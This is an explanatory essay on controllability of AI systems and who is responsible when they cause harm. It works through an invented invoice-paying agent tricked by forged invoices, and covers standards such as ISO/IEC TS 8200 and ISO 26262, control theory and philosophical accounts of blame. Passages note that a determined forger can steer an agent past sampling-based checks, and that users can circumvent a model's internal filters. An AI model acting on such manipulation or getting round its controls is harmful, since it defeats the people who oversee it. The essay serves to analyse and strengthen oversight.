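# Controllability of AI systems and responsibility for their behaviour

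## Control, controllability and kinds of responsibility

An AI system is controllable, in the setting where people use it, if someone outside the system can observe it and change what it does. Responsibility for the system's behaviour is a separate question of who had a duty to prevent a harm, who deserves blame for it and who must pay. The two are connected whenever an AI system does damage and someone asks who could have stopped it.

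MyCity, a chatbot New York City launched in 2024 to advise people starting a business, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to give that answer. The journalists and watchdogs who investigated found it hard to establish who was legally responsible. MyCity only gave advice, whereas an AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, expects agents to split tasks among thousands of subagents, making it hard for any human to reconstruct who or what decided each step.

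### The invoice agent

An invented case helps separate the questions. A wholesale firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, checks them against the firm's orders, enters suppliers and their bank details in the accounts, and releases the payments. It then starts paying false invoices, which an outsider has made by copying real orders from a real supplier and putting in new bank details. The outsider disappears with the money, and the firm still owes the real supplier.

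A clerk in the accounts department supervises the agent, using a screen that lists its payments and a button that stops it. The clerk pressed the button only after the money had gone. The firm had bought the agent from a provider, a company that builds AI systems and supplies them to others. The provider had built it on a model trained by another company, the model developer.

Real firms are close to this arrangement. The payments news site PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that an AI able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can concentrate decades of financial controls in a single identity. Accounts departments traditionally split those steps among several people so that no employee can both invent a supplier and pay it.

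So who was in control?

| Party | What it could have changed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk (the supervisor) | Could halt the agent with the stop button | Watched the screen and let the agent run |
| Firm (the deployer, which uses the agent under its own authority) | Could demand a second signature or withdraw the agent's access to the bank | Let the agent enter suppliers, approve invoices and pay them alone; put the clerk in charge of watching |
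| Provider | Could add checks and alarms, or redesign the screen | Sold the agent without a check on changed bank details |
| Model developer | Could train the model to cope better with forged documents | Trained a general-purpose model; never saw the firm's payments |

Each row supports a different answer to the question of who was in control. The clerk was the last person able to halt a payment, but the firm had decided how much the agent could do alone, and the provider had decided what the clerk would see. One could even argue that the outsider was in control, since the agent did what the outsider wanted. These answers do not really compete, because each uses "control" in a different sense: the power to halt, to set limits, to design, or simply to influence the result.

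### Controllability, control, oversight and autonomy

Controllability is a property of the system. If someone outside the agent can see its payments and halt it on command, the agent is controllable to that extent, even when nobody is supervising it. ISO/IEC's specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) likewise describes the features a system needs and leaves open who controls it.

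Control means comparing what an AI system does with what it should do and correcting the difference. The controller may be an authorised human or another agent outside the system. Controllers act on the system through control points, which are parts of its interface, such as a stop button. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a transfer of control passes control points from one controller to another but does not involve any actual control. For example, a clerk who takes over the stop button but does not monitor the system has received a control point without exercising control.

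*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation designates and trains people to monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. Control can happen without oversight. If a technician in the firm's IT department notices odd transfers by chance and revokes the agent's bank login, the technician has controlled the agent without having an oversight role.

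It is more worrying when the clerk holds the post of supervisor but the button does nothing. Gaube and colleagues warn that such badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) sets a usable threshold by defining an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor consciously and intervene, and is in a position to do so. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every payment without reading it takes part in the decisions but does not meet this threshold.

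*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For example, the provider could sell the invoice agent, with the same model and bank access, in a version that asks for approval before every payment or in one that never asks.

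*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the two highest levels: an approver has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and at the observer level the agent makes all the decisions. The approver level would probably have made no difference here, though it sounds prudent for payments. A well-forged invoice is not an obstacle to the agent, so the agent would have had no reason to ask.

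An agent's autonomy does not by itself determine how controllable it is. An agent that pays bills all night without asking may have a working stop button, while one that asks before every payment may offer no way to recall a payment. In practice, though, the two properties are partly related. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, a user in the collaborator role can take over the agent's work at any time, whereas a user in the consultant role can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over directly. When designers remove the user from the work, they may also remove some of the points at which the user could exercise control.

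Oversight depends more strictly on controllability, because nobody can oversee an agent that displays nothing and accepts no commands. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for oversight.

### Kinds of responsibility

Like "control", "responsible" can mean several things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the sentence "A is responsible for O", where A is an actor and O an occurrence, and adapt four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

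*Causal responsibility* means being a cause, though not necessarily the only or the main one. They suggest that a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The forged invoices, the missing check on bank details, the agent's freedom to pay alone and the clerk's inaction together suffice for the loss. If the firm had demanded a second signature from someone who checked the bank details, the remaining conditions would no longer have sufficed, so the firm's decision to let the agent pay alone was a cause. By the same test, the clerk's inaction and the provider's omission were also causes. Many people can be causally responsible under this test, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that they are all at fault.

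*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for judging whether a role is fair: the duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A clerk's role fails the last criterion if the clerk must watch every payment and also answer suppliers' calls all day. Governments are now pressing firms to settle such roles in advance. Singapore announced guidance on this for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The guidance calls for organisations to allocate clear responsibilities inside and outside the firm, including in their dealings with model developers, according to the law firm CMS in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework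 at Davos*. Allocating responsibilities on paper creates a role but does not show that the person in it can perform it.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. In negligence, the most common route to liability in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Other routes do not require the defendant to be at fault. Under vicarious liability, for instance, an employer is liable for a civil wrong that an employee commits.

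*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An occurrence is *attributable* to an actor who brought it about voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, so that it makes sense to ask that actor for reasons. The actor is *accountable*, and deserves blame, only if the actor also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. Porter and colleagues exclude the AI agent from both kinds because, they argue, it cannot choose not to act as it does. They also exclude it from liability because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. The invoice agent is therefore responsible only in the sense that it has tasks and causes things. On their account, a firm can be morally responsible, but only in a weak sense that reduces to that of the people who make it up.

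The four senses are linked. Being a cause is necessary for liability and for moral attributability. A legal duty is necessary for liability, and a breached moral duty or standard is necessary for moral accountability. None of these conditions is sufficient. In an earlier version of the paper, Porter and colleagues concede that vicarious liability complicates the causal requirement, and they describe punishing or blaming a role-holder who does not meet the other conditions as scapegoating. The clerk is an obvious candidate for scapegoating, because people looking for a culprit could easily settle on someone who had the role and was a cause.

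The O, what someone is responsible for, also needs to be stated precisely. "Who is responsible for the incident?" does not distinguish between the clerk's failure to press the button, the firm's decision about signatures, the provider's omission and the loss itself. The clerk may be to blame for an hour's inattention without being to blame for a payment system that depended on one person's attention.

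### The control and knowledge conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if they had enough control over it and were sufficiently aware of what it involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard reading of control, on which the person could have done otherwise. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could *practically* have done otherwise, using a hypothetical case. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees a collision coming, but the radio link fails before the operator can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous operation with its cameras caked in salt and does not identify the other vessel in time. Several of that vessel's crew die.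 The missing command is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no practical way of sending it. But perhaps the operator could have warned the other crew, and if so, failing to do that needs its own assessment. Similarly, a dead stop button excuses the clerk's failure to halt the agent, but it may not excuse the clerk's failure to ring the bank.

For the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless if he did not know what the button did. The entry lists four things he may need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives open to him. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether John is to blame only if he foresaw a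 broken arm, or whether it is enough that he foresaw someone might get hurt. Similarly, the clerk might need to have foreseen this particular fraud, or only that the agent might pay the wrong people.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to make payments. The provider put the agent's stop button in a settings menu, and nobody at the firm knows about it. A clerk sees a suspicious payment and believes that nothing can be done. The agent is controllable, since it would halt if someone pressed the button. But nobody at the firm has control through that button, because people cannot use a means of correction they do not know exists. Most philosophers would treat this as a failure of the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some philosophers make knowledge a component of control.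 On their view, the clerk also lacked control in the moral sense. Either way, the clerk is not directly to blame for not pressing the button.

Most philosophers, however, think that ignorance does not excuse people when it is their own fault, as it would be if John had thrown away the operating booklet unread. A clerk who skipped the training session has less of an excuse than one whose firm held none. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the clerk is to blame for skipping the session only if the clerk knew at the time that skipping it was wrong and might leave a gap in their knowledge. Taken strictly, this argument excuses a great many people. Its critics reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems blameworthy. The two camps disagree about a clerk who learned about the button in training but did not think of it on the day. For practical purposes the critics' view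 is better, since on the strict view people could escape blame simply by not thinking about what they were doing.

Controllability alone satisfies neither condition for responsibility. It determines how the agent will respond if someone presses the button, but not whether the clerk was free to press it or what the clerk knew. The clerk may not have been free to press it if, for example, a manager had forbidden staff to interrupt payments. Poor controllability can rule out the clerk as the responsible person, but it may also direct attention to others. The provider controlled where to put the button and the firm controlled whether to train its staff, although neither was watching the payments. When harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

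Anyone who must judge such a case, after the loss or before the firm switches the agent on, has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. What does "controllable" mean here, and on whose definition?
2. Could anyone have controlled the agent in its context of use, with the permissions, speed and staff it actually had?
3. Did the clerk have control, or only the job of supervising?
4. Which choices by the firm, the provider and the model developer determined what the clerk could do?
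5. If nobody had adequate control, who should answer for the harm, if anyone?
6. Who is liable under AI and product law?
7. Did control change hands before the harm, as it does between an automated car and its driver, and who held it at the time?
8. How far does the record of an actual incident allow an answer to each of these?
9. Which disputes about responsibility would remain even if everyone agreed on how controllable the system was?

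## Choosing a definition of controllability

A provider that promises the invoice agent is controllable and a firm that later complains it is not may both be right, because engineers use the word in at least three ways. In control theory, the mathematics of steering things that change over time, a system is controllable if inputs can bring it to any state. In vehicle safety, controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. For AI systems, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define it as a property that lets someone outside the system intervene in what it does.

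### Control theory and Kalman's condition

Control theorists describe a system by its *state*, a list of numbers that contains everything about the present that matters for the future. In a linear system with $n$ such numbers, the state changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the input that the controller chooses. The matrix $A$ determines how the state develops without any input, and $B$ determines how an input changes it. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs leads from one to the other.

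Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a way to check this without trying out any inputs. One writes the following blocks of columns side by side:

$$[\,B \;\; AB \;\; A^2B \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank $n$, which means that $n$ of its columns are linearly independent. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which an input moves the state immediately. The columns of $AB$ are the directions in which the same input has moved the state one step later, and so on. If these directions span the state space, the controller can combine inputs to reach any state. Steps beyond the $n$th never add a new direction, so the matrix includes no terms after $A^{n-1}B$.

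A much simplified invoice agent shows the test at work. Let $s$ be the amount by which the agent's total spending exceeds the firm's budget, and $r$ the amount by which its daily spending exceeds the plan, both in thousands of euros. Each day the overspend grows by $r$. The firm can change the daily rate by an amount $u$:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t + u_t$$

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

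The columns $B$ and $AB$ are independent, so the rank is 2 and the agent passes. The firm cannot set the total directly, but it can correct it by changing the daily rate. If spending is 6 over budget and running at the planned rate, the firm cuts the daily rate by 6 for one day and then restores it. After two days, the overspend and the deviation from the planned rate are both zero.

Now suppose that the firm cannot change the agent's daily rate and can only claim refunds from suppliers. A refund changes the total and leaves the rate alone:

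$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns are identical, so the rank is 1 and the agent fails the rank test. If it overspends by 3 a day, the firm can keep the total on budget by claiming back 3 a day forever, but no sequence of refunds will bring the daily rate back to the plan.

Both examples use the same agent, with the same matrix $A$, and differ only in the control point. So even in pure mathematics, controllability is a property of a system together with its control points, and a provider can create or remove it by moving a control point.

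Kalman's condition leaves out two things that matter in practice. It puts no limit on the size of an input, whereas a real firm cannot cut its spending below zero. It also does not require that the controller can see the system's state. Control theorists treat that as a separate property, *observability*, with its own rank test, so a system can be controllable in their sense even when the controller cannot tell what state the system is in.

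### Why large models have no such test

Kalman's condition requires two fixed matrices, which a large language model does not have. The effect of a prompt depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so no single $B$ describes what prompts do. The developer has the model's weights and therefore, in a sense, its equations, but these are nonlinear and contain billions of parameters. Rank conditions exist for nonlinear systems, but they require smooth equations and in general only determine what a controller can do near the current state.

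*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as a black box and estimates its controllability by sampling. It describes a conversation as a control system. The state is the text or image the model just produced, the input is the user's next prompt, and a measuring function turns the output into a comparable value, such as its length or formality. A value is *reachable* from a given opening if some series of prompts produces it. The model is *controllable* on a set of values if a user can reach every value in the set from every opening.

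Prompts are strings of symbols, so a user can never reach more than a countable number of values, even on a continuous scale such as formality. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by accepting a near miss within a chosen margin, which divides the scale into a finite number of bins. They then prove how many samples one needs. With $N$ possible outcomes, a tolerated risk of error $\delta$ and a threshold $p$ below which an outcome counts as negligible, the number of samples $m$ must satisfy

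$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

Suppose the provider wants to know whether prompts can get the agent to pay, hold or reject an invoice from a given starting point. For these three outcomes, the formula gives 408 samples at 95 per cent confidence, ignoring outcomes that occur less than once in a hundred tries. If an outcome has not appeared by then, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that it is either unreachable or rarer than one in a hundred. To get from reachability to controllability, the provider repeats this from many starting points and keeps only the outcomes reached from all of them.

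A major advantage of the guarantee is that it requires no knowledge of how the model works. Its weakness is the word "rarer", because how often an outcome appears depends on which prompts the provider sampled, and a forger chooses prompts deliberately. A provider could sample ordinary invoices thousands of times, never see the agent pay an impostor, and still learn rather little about what a determined outsider can make it do.

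Cheng and colleagues applied the method to text and image models and found that the models were rarely controllable, even on simple tasks, and that results varied widely between models, tasks and settings. They conclude that engineers should analyse controllability case by case instead of assuming it. This advice is useful to providers choosing between models and to anyone who doubts a claim that the right prompt will make an agent behave as intended.

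The control-theoretic definition, though, is poorly suited to judging responsibility. It requires only that a successful series of inputs exists. Cheng and colleagues expressly set aside how a controller would find it, so an agent would count as controllable even if the only prompt that stops it is one no clerk would think of. The definition is also far too demanding, because it requires that the invoice agent can be brought into every possible state. Someone only needs to be able to halt it from any state it might be in. Making "halted" the only target state brings the definition close to the one that ISO and IEC use for AI systems.

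Large models may still be controllable without an exact test. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out that engineers never fully worked out the behaviour of jet engines or chemical reactors either. They measured a few important quantities while the machine was running and corrected them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose doing the same for generative models, with controllers that act on the model as it produces its output. They argue that retraining alone is not enough because safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and developers cannot list all of these in advance.

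Their informal definition is less helpful. They call AI controllable when it reliably behaves in specified acceptable ways and avoids undesirable ones, which describes a system that somebody has already controlled well. Under this definition, the false payments would themselves be evidence that the invoice agent was uncontrollable. We could then no longer say that someone could have stopped the agent but didn't, and a person trying to find who was responsible needs to be able to say that.

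### Vehicle safety: could the people involved avoid the harm?

Car makers use a definition of controllability based on people's ability to avoid harm. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) belongs to the ISO 26262 series, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the series' definition as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures. These persons can include the driver, the passengers and people near the vehicle, so a pedestrian who can jump aside adds to the controllability of a braking fault.

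Analysts give each hazardous event three ratings: severity (S), exposure to the driving situation in which it could happen (E), and controllability (C). Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The table shows how the result changes with the controllability class when severity and exposure stay fixed.

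| Class | Meaning | Drivers or other road users usually able to avoid harm | Level if people could die and the situation is common (S3, E4) | Level if victims would probably survive and the situation is less common (S2, E3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage | No ASIL | No ASIL |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B | QM |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more, but under 99% | C | A |
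| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D | B |

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has followed this part of the standard to analyse systems that steer a car along the middle of its lane. A fault in such a system could turn the wheel towards the next lane at motorway speed. This event rates S3 because a crash could kill, and E4 because motorway driving is common. If the steering motor is so weak that practically any driver can hold the wheel against it, the event is C1 and the manufacturer must develop the system to level B. If the motor is strong enough to overpower many drivers, the event is C3 and the required level is D. S3, E4 and C3 are the highest ratings on their scales, as EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* notes. Developing a system to a higher level costs more money. According to EE World, manufacturers must calculate the probability of hardware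 failure for levels B, C and D but not for A, so in the table's last column a move from C2 to C3 is enough to trigger that requirement.

The class can change while the motor stays the same. A driver with both hands on the wheel may be able to correct a fault that a driver with both hands in their lap cannot, so the same fault in the same car could be C2 in one situation and C3 in the other. Analysts therefore assign the class to a hazardous event in a particular driving situation, not to the car itself. This definition shows the dependence on context more plainly than any other in wide use.

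The percentages describe road users in general. Class C2 allows for up to one in ten being unable to avoid the harm, so if a C2 fault kills someone, the driver may have been one of them. The rating is some evidence of what drivers can usually do, but it does not show that this driver was to blame.

The less people on the road can do to save themselves, the more care ISO 26262 requires in the design. This seems a sound principle well beyond cars, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to be optimistic about drivers, because assuming quick reactions makes the engineering cheaper. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), published by the motor maker Protean Electric, identifies controllability as the critical factor in the rating and finds the standard unclear about how to build the evidence for the chosen class. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, which quotes the 90 per cent threshold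 for C2, notes that analysts must make many assumptions even with the standard's own examples.

The definition is hard to apply when nobody is there to react. *Controllability and Driving Automation* describes two options for analysing a vehicle with no human driver to intervene. Analysts can treat every hazardous event as uncontrollable, which leads to very strict requirements, or they can use another method and fail to conform to the standard. The paper suggests updating the definition for such cases. ISO has marked the 2018 edition for revision.

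ISO 26262 applies only to road vehicles, but its approach to controllability also works well for the invoice agent. The measure would be the share of competent clerks who, with this screen and this workload, would stop a false payment in time. With the same model and stop button, that share would be close to zero if the agent released each payment as soon as it approved it, but might be high if the firm held all payments to new bank accounts for a day. Someone would still have to measure the share, which is hard because fraud is rare and clerks who know they are in a test pay more attention.

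### ISO/IEC TS 8200: two conditions

The definition written for AI systems comes from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology, and ISO and IEC developed it further in a technical specification, TS 8200, in April 2024. Controllability in this sense is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. ISO/IEC gives two conditions under which a system can achieve it:

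1. The system can represent its states to a controller in such a way that the controller can control it.
2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and doing so changes its state.

The first condition resembles what control theorists call observability, and the second resembles a weaker form of what they call controllability. ISO/IEC puts both under one name. Its wording makes the conditions sufficient but not clearly necessary, so a strict reader could argue that someone who presses a stop button without seeing anything can also intervene. In practice it is better to require both conditions, because control starts with a comparison, which depends on observing the system.

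Because the first condition includes the phrase "in such a way that the controller can control it", the invoice agent's screen can satisfy the condition for one purpose and fail it for another. Suppose the screen lists each supplier's name and the amount, but not the bank account. It shows all that the clerk needs to keep daily spending under a limit, but it is useless for catching impostors, since the forged invoices carry a real supplier's name and plausible amounts.

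ISO/IEC's term for the instruction side of this is *span of control*, the set of control points on which a controller can act for a specific purpose. (In management, the same phrase means the number of people who report to one boss.) A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a part of the system that receives signals. To stop only the payments to changed bank accounts, a controller would need a function that holds individual payments or locks the supplier list. The clerk has only the button, which stops all payments, so honest suppliers go unpaid along with the impostor.

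The outsider influenced the invoice agent but was not its controller under the specification's definition, which requires a controller to be "authorised". Nobody had authorised the outsider.

### States and handovers in TS 8200

Both conditions refer to states, and ISO/IEC recommends, among other things, that a state last long enough for someone to test it and act on it. This recommendation addresses what went wrong with the payments. An agent that approves and pays an invoice in the same second has no usable state between approval and payment. If the provider adds a waiting period, it creates a state in which intervention can still help.

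A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including those people are uncertain about. ISO/IEC distinguishes safety from correct operation. In its example, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay it. The system has failed to operate as specified but has not entered an unsafe state. The invoice agent entered an unsafe state while operating as specified. It matched invoices to orders and paid them, but the money went to a thief, and a log that records only errors would not have shown this.

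An *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for instructions or cannot carry out feasible ones. ISO/IEC lists a break in communication, a shortage of resources and security problems among the causes. The term is much narrower than in everyday speech. An agent that pays thousands of false invoices is out of control in this sense only if it would not obey a command to stop, for example because the command never reaches it.

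ISO/IEC also warns that designers may be unable to list all of a system's states in advance, particularly if they built it with deep learning, and that some changes of state have irreversible side effects. For example, halting the invoice agent prevents the next payment but does not reverse the last one. According to ISO/IEC, control is effective only if its side effects are acceptable, the controller uses the correct span of control, and the control works as intended. A system can therefore meet the two conditions for controllability even if a particular attempt to control it fails.

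Control passes from one controller to another through *disengagement*, in which the old controller releases a set of control points, and *engagement*, in which the new one takes them over. In the original project proposal, ISO/IEC described transfer of control as happening between an AI system and a human or another external agent. In the published specification, it is a change of controller, and an AI system does not control itself. So the invoice agent was not in control before the clerk took over. Either another controller held the control points or nobody did, which makes it somewhat harder to blame the agent.

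A provider may build the control into the product itself, for example with a program that blocks any payment above €10,000. ISO/IEC treats such a product as a *system of systems*, in which one system does the AI work and another provides the controllability functions. The second counts as an external agent even when both come in the same package, so "external" means outside the part that does the AI work, not outside the product. This makes sense because a program can react in milliseconds, much faster than a clerk. But buyers may overlook that a system can therefore be controllable under TS 8200 even if no human can stop it. A firm that wants a person to have that power must ask for it separately.

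The terminology standard's definition of "autonomous" can mislead in a similar way. Under ISO/IEC (2022), a system is autonomous only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. By that definition the invoice agent is merely automated, because it never decides to do anything other than pay invoices. Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" for the extent to which an agent works without its user, so they would call the same agent highly autonomous. Someone who reads in a contract that an agent is "not autonomous" should find out which meaning the provider intended.

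### User controllability and human oversight

TS 8200 treats controllability mainly as a matter of functions. ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), focuses more on the user. It defines *user controllability* as the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner. A related quality, *intervenability*, is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. Unlike controllability in TS 8200, both qualities come in degrees and depend on time, which makes a large difference in practice. An agent whose stop command takes an hour to work can carry out instructions, and so could satisfy TS 8200's second condition, but its user controllability is poor.

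The draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems*, has been voted on, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a guide for software architects, lists a final draft. arc42's summary puts user controllability under ease of interaction with a system and intervenability under security. Placing intervenability under security is slightly surprising, since the same model has a separate heading for safety.

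Some researchers want to separate the two ideas further. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) starts from the observation that people use AI to save themselves work. Controllability defeats this purpose if it means directing the whole course of an interaction. Users should not have to monitor the AI in detail or intervene repeatedly, but they should be able to intervene when it matters. This is surely right for the invoice agent, since a clerk who had to direct every payment would save little work by using it.

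Human oversight requires controllability but does not follow from it. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. ISO/IEC opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025, and the public enquiry in Germany on ISO/IEC's text ran until 16 February 2026. The British version, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also a draft from November 2025. Citations should therefore identify the guidance as a draft and distinguish it from prEN 18229-3, a European draft on the same subject.

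### Does the definition leave responsibility unassigned?

ISO/IEC TS 8200 leaves open who or what does the controlling. One could fairly object that people need to know this after an accident. The provider can say that the invoice agent had a screen and a working stop button. The firm can say that it bought a controllable agent, and the clerk can say that nobody asked them to check bank details. All three statements may be true, and still nobody is responsible for the stolen money. Worse, a certificate of controllability might reassure the firm so much that it never decides who should use the controls.

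Some definitions avoid the problem by including authority. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines human controllability as requiring that AI systems remain under human authority, that operators can make final decisions on their own authority, and that organisations provide accountability mechanisms and audit trails. Under this definition, an invoice agent with a stop button that always works is not controllable if the clerk needs a manager's permission to press it.

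A definition of controllability that includes authority covers too much. It would call an agent "uncontrollable" both when a button does not work and when a manager forbids people to press it, although the provider is probably responsible for the button and the firm for the manager. The agent could even become uncontrollable because the manager sent an email, with no change to the software. If the definition leaves authority out, we can say accurately that the agent was controllable and that the firm prevented its own clerk from controlling it. This description also identifies the firm as the party that should explain itself.

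Leaving roles out of the definition also means that the same test works however they are assigned. One can apply ISO/IEC's two conditions to each possible controller in turn. The clerk sees names and amounts and can halt everything. A technician in the IT department may see the complete logs, including the bank accounts, and can revoke the agent's access to the bank. The provider can change the software but may see none of the firm's payments. If the definition had named the supervisor as the controller, the test would not have covered the technician, who may have been in the best position to stop the fraud. If the firm reorganises its accounts department, it can repeat the test without a new definition.

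Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, offers a way to keep the advantages of both approaches. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, proposes three separate tests of whether human involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. Contestability concerns the people affected by a decision, who need to know that AI played a part and have an effective way to challenge the decision. In the invoice case, this would include the real supplier, who had no access to any control point and has still not been paid. TS 8200 has no role for such people because they are not controllers. Crick's contestability test includes them without broadening the definition of controllability.

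The objection does succeed against anyone who treats TS 8200 as a complete account of responsibility, because the definition does not specify who the controller is. Both conditions refer to "a controller", and whether a display enables a controller to act depends on who is looking at it. The word "authorised" also implies that someone has given permission, but the definition does not specify who may give it. Contracts, job descriptions and laws such as the EU AI Act have to settle both questions.

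TS 8200 is therefore the best starting point for judging responsibility, provided that the assessment goes beyond "the agent is controllable". A usable statement names the controller and the purpose, gives a time limit, as user controllability does, and specifies the circumstances, as the vehicle classes do. For example, during office hours the clerk could halt all further payments within seconds, but the clerk could not at any time identify a payment to a changed bank account before the money left. After a loss, the provider will quote the first half of that sentence, although the second half bears on whether the clerk could have prevented the loss.

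## Testing whether a system can be controlled in its context of use

Such a statement about the invoice agent needs evidence from the firm's own accounts department. The provider can demonstrate a stop button on its own premises, but only the firm knows how quickly its bank moves money and who sits at the screen. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as the system, find out who holds each control point, compare how quickly harm could occur with how quickly someone could intervene, and then test the controls.

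### Drawing the system's boundary

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a factory line where machines make products and a human inspector checks their quality. They draw the same setup in two ways. In one drawing, the machines are the system, and the inspector stands outside it and rejects faulty products. In the other, the machines and the inspector form a single system.

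People may reach different conclusions from the same facts if they draw the system's boundary differently. Suppose a factory's machines make a cracked part, the inspector misses it and a customer gets hurt. If the system is the machines alone, it failed when it made the part, and the inspector failed to correct it from outside. If the system includes the inspector, it failed only when the part left the factory, because its checking stage exists to catch cracked parts. The inspector is then one component among several, and the outside controllers are the managers, who set the speed of the line and so decided how long the inspector has to check each part. The inspector's mistake looks like an individual lapse under the first boundary, but possibly like a design fault under the second.

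Manheim and Homewood treat the boundary as management's decision about how to document the line, but one that can affect how the firm runs the line in practice. Wherever a firm draws the boundary, they want it to state how it supervises the system, for what purpose, and how the arrangement achieves that purpose.

When judging responsibility, drawing the system's boundary consistently matters more than where it is drawn. Suppose a clerk oversees an AI agent that pays a firm's invoices. The agent's provider could count the clerk as part of the system in its advertising, promising that "a person watches every payment", then exclude the clerk after a theft and claim that the product worked and the clerk failed. An assessor can prevent this by assessing both whether the clerk could control the agent and whether the firm's managers could control the agent and clerk together. The managers may well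 have been unable to, for example if they saw no payments until the monthly accounts.

Software has boundaries of this kind too. A language model may produce an unacceptable answer in its written reasoning and discard it before replying. Manheim and Homewood count the whole reasoning model as the system, so the filtering is a control within it. If a user gets round such a control by retraining the model or rewriting its standing instructions, they call this a failure or circumvention of the control, not the absence of one. The distinction is useful after a loss, because a provider that never supplied a check on bank details has a different failure to explain than a firm that switched the check off.

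### Layers and levels of control

Once the boundary is in place, an assessor can look for controls beyond the clerk's screen. Manheim and Homewood adopt a framework that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum developed in 2021 for autonomous weapons. It has three layers: the technical layer of machines and software, the sociotechnical layer of people working with them, and the governance layer of rules and institutions. It also distinguishes the periods before, during and after deployment. A firm can place each of its safeguards in one of the nine resulting cells.

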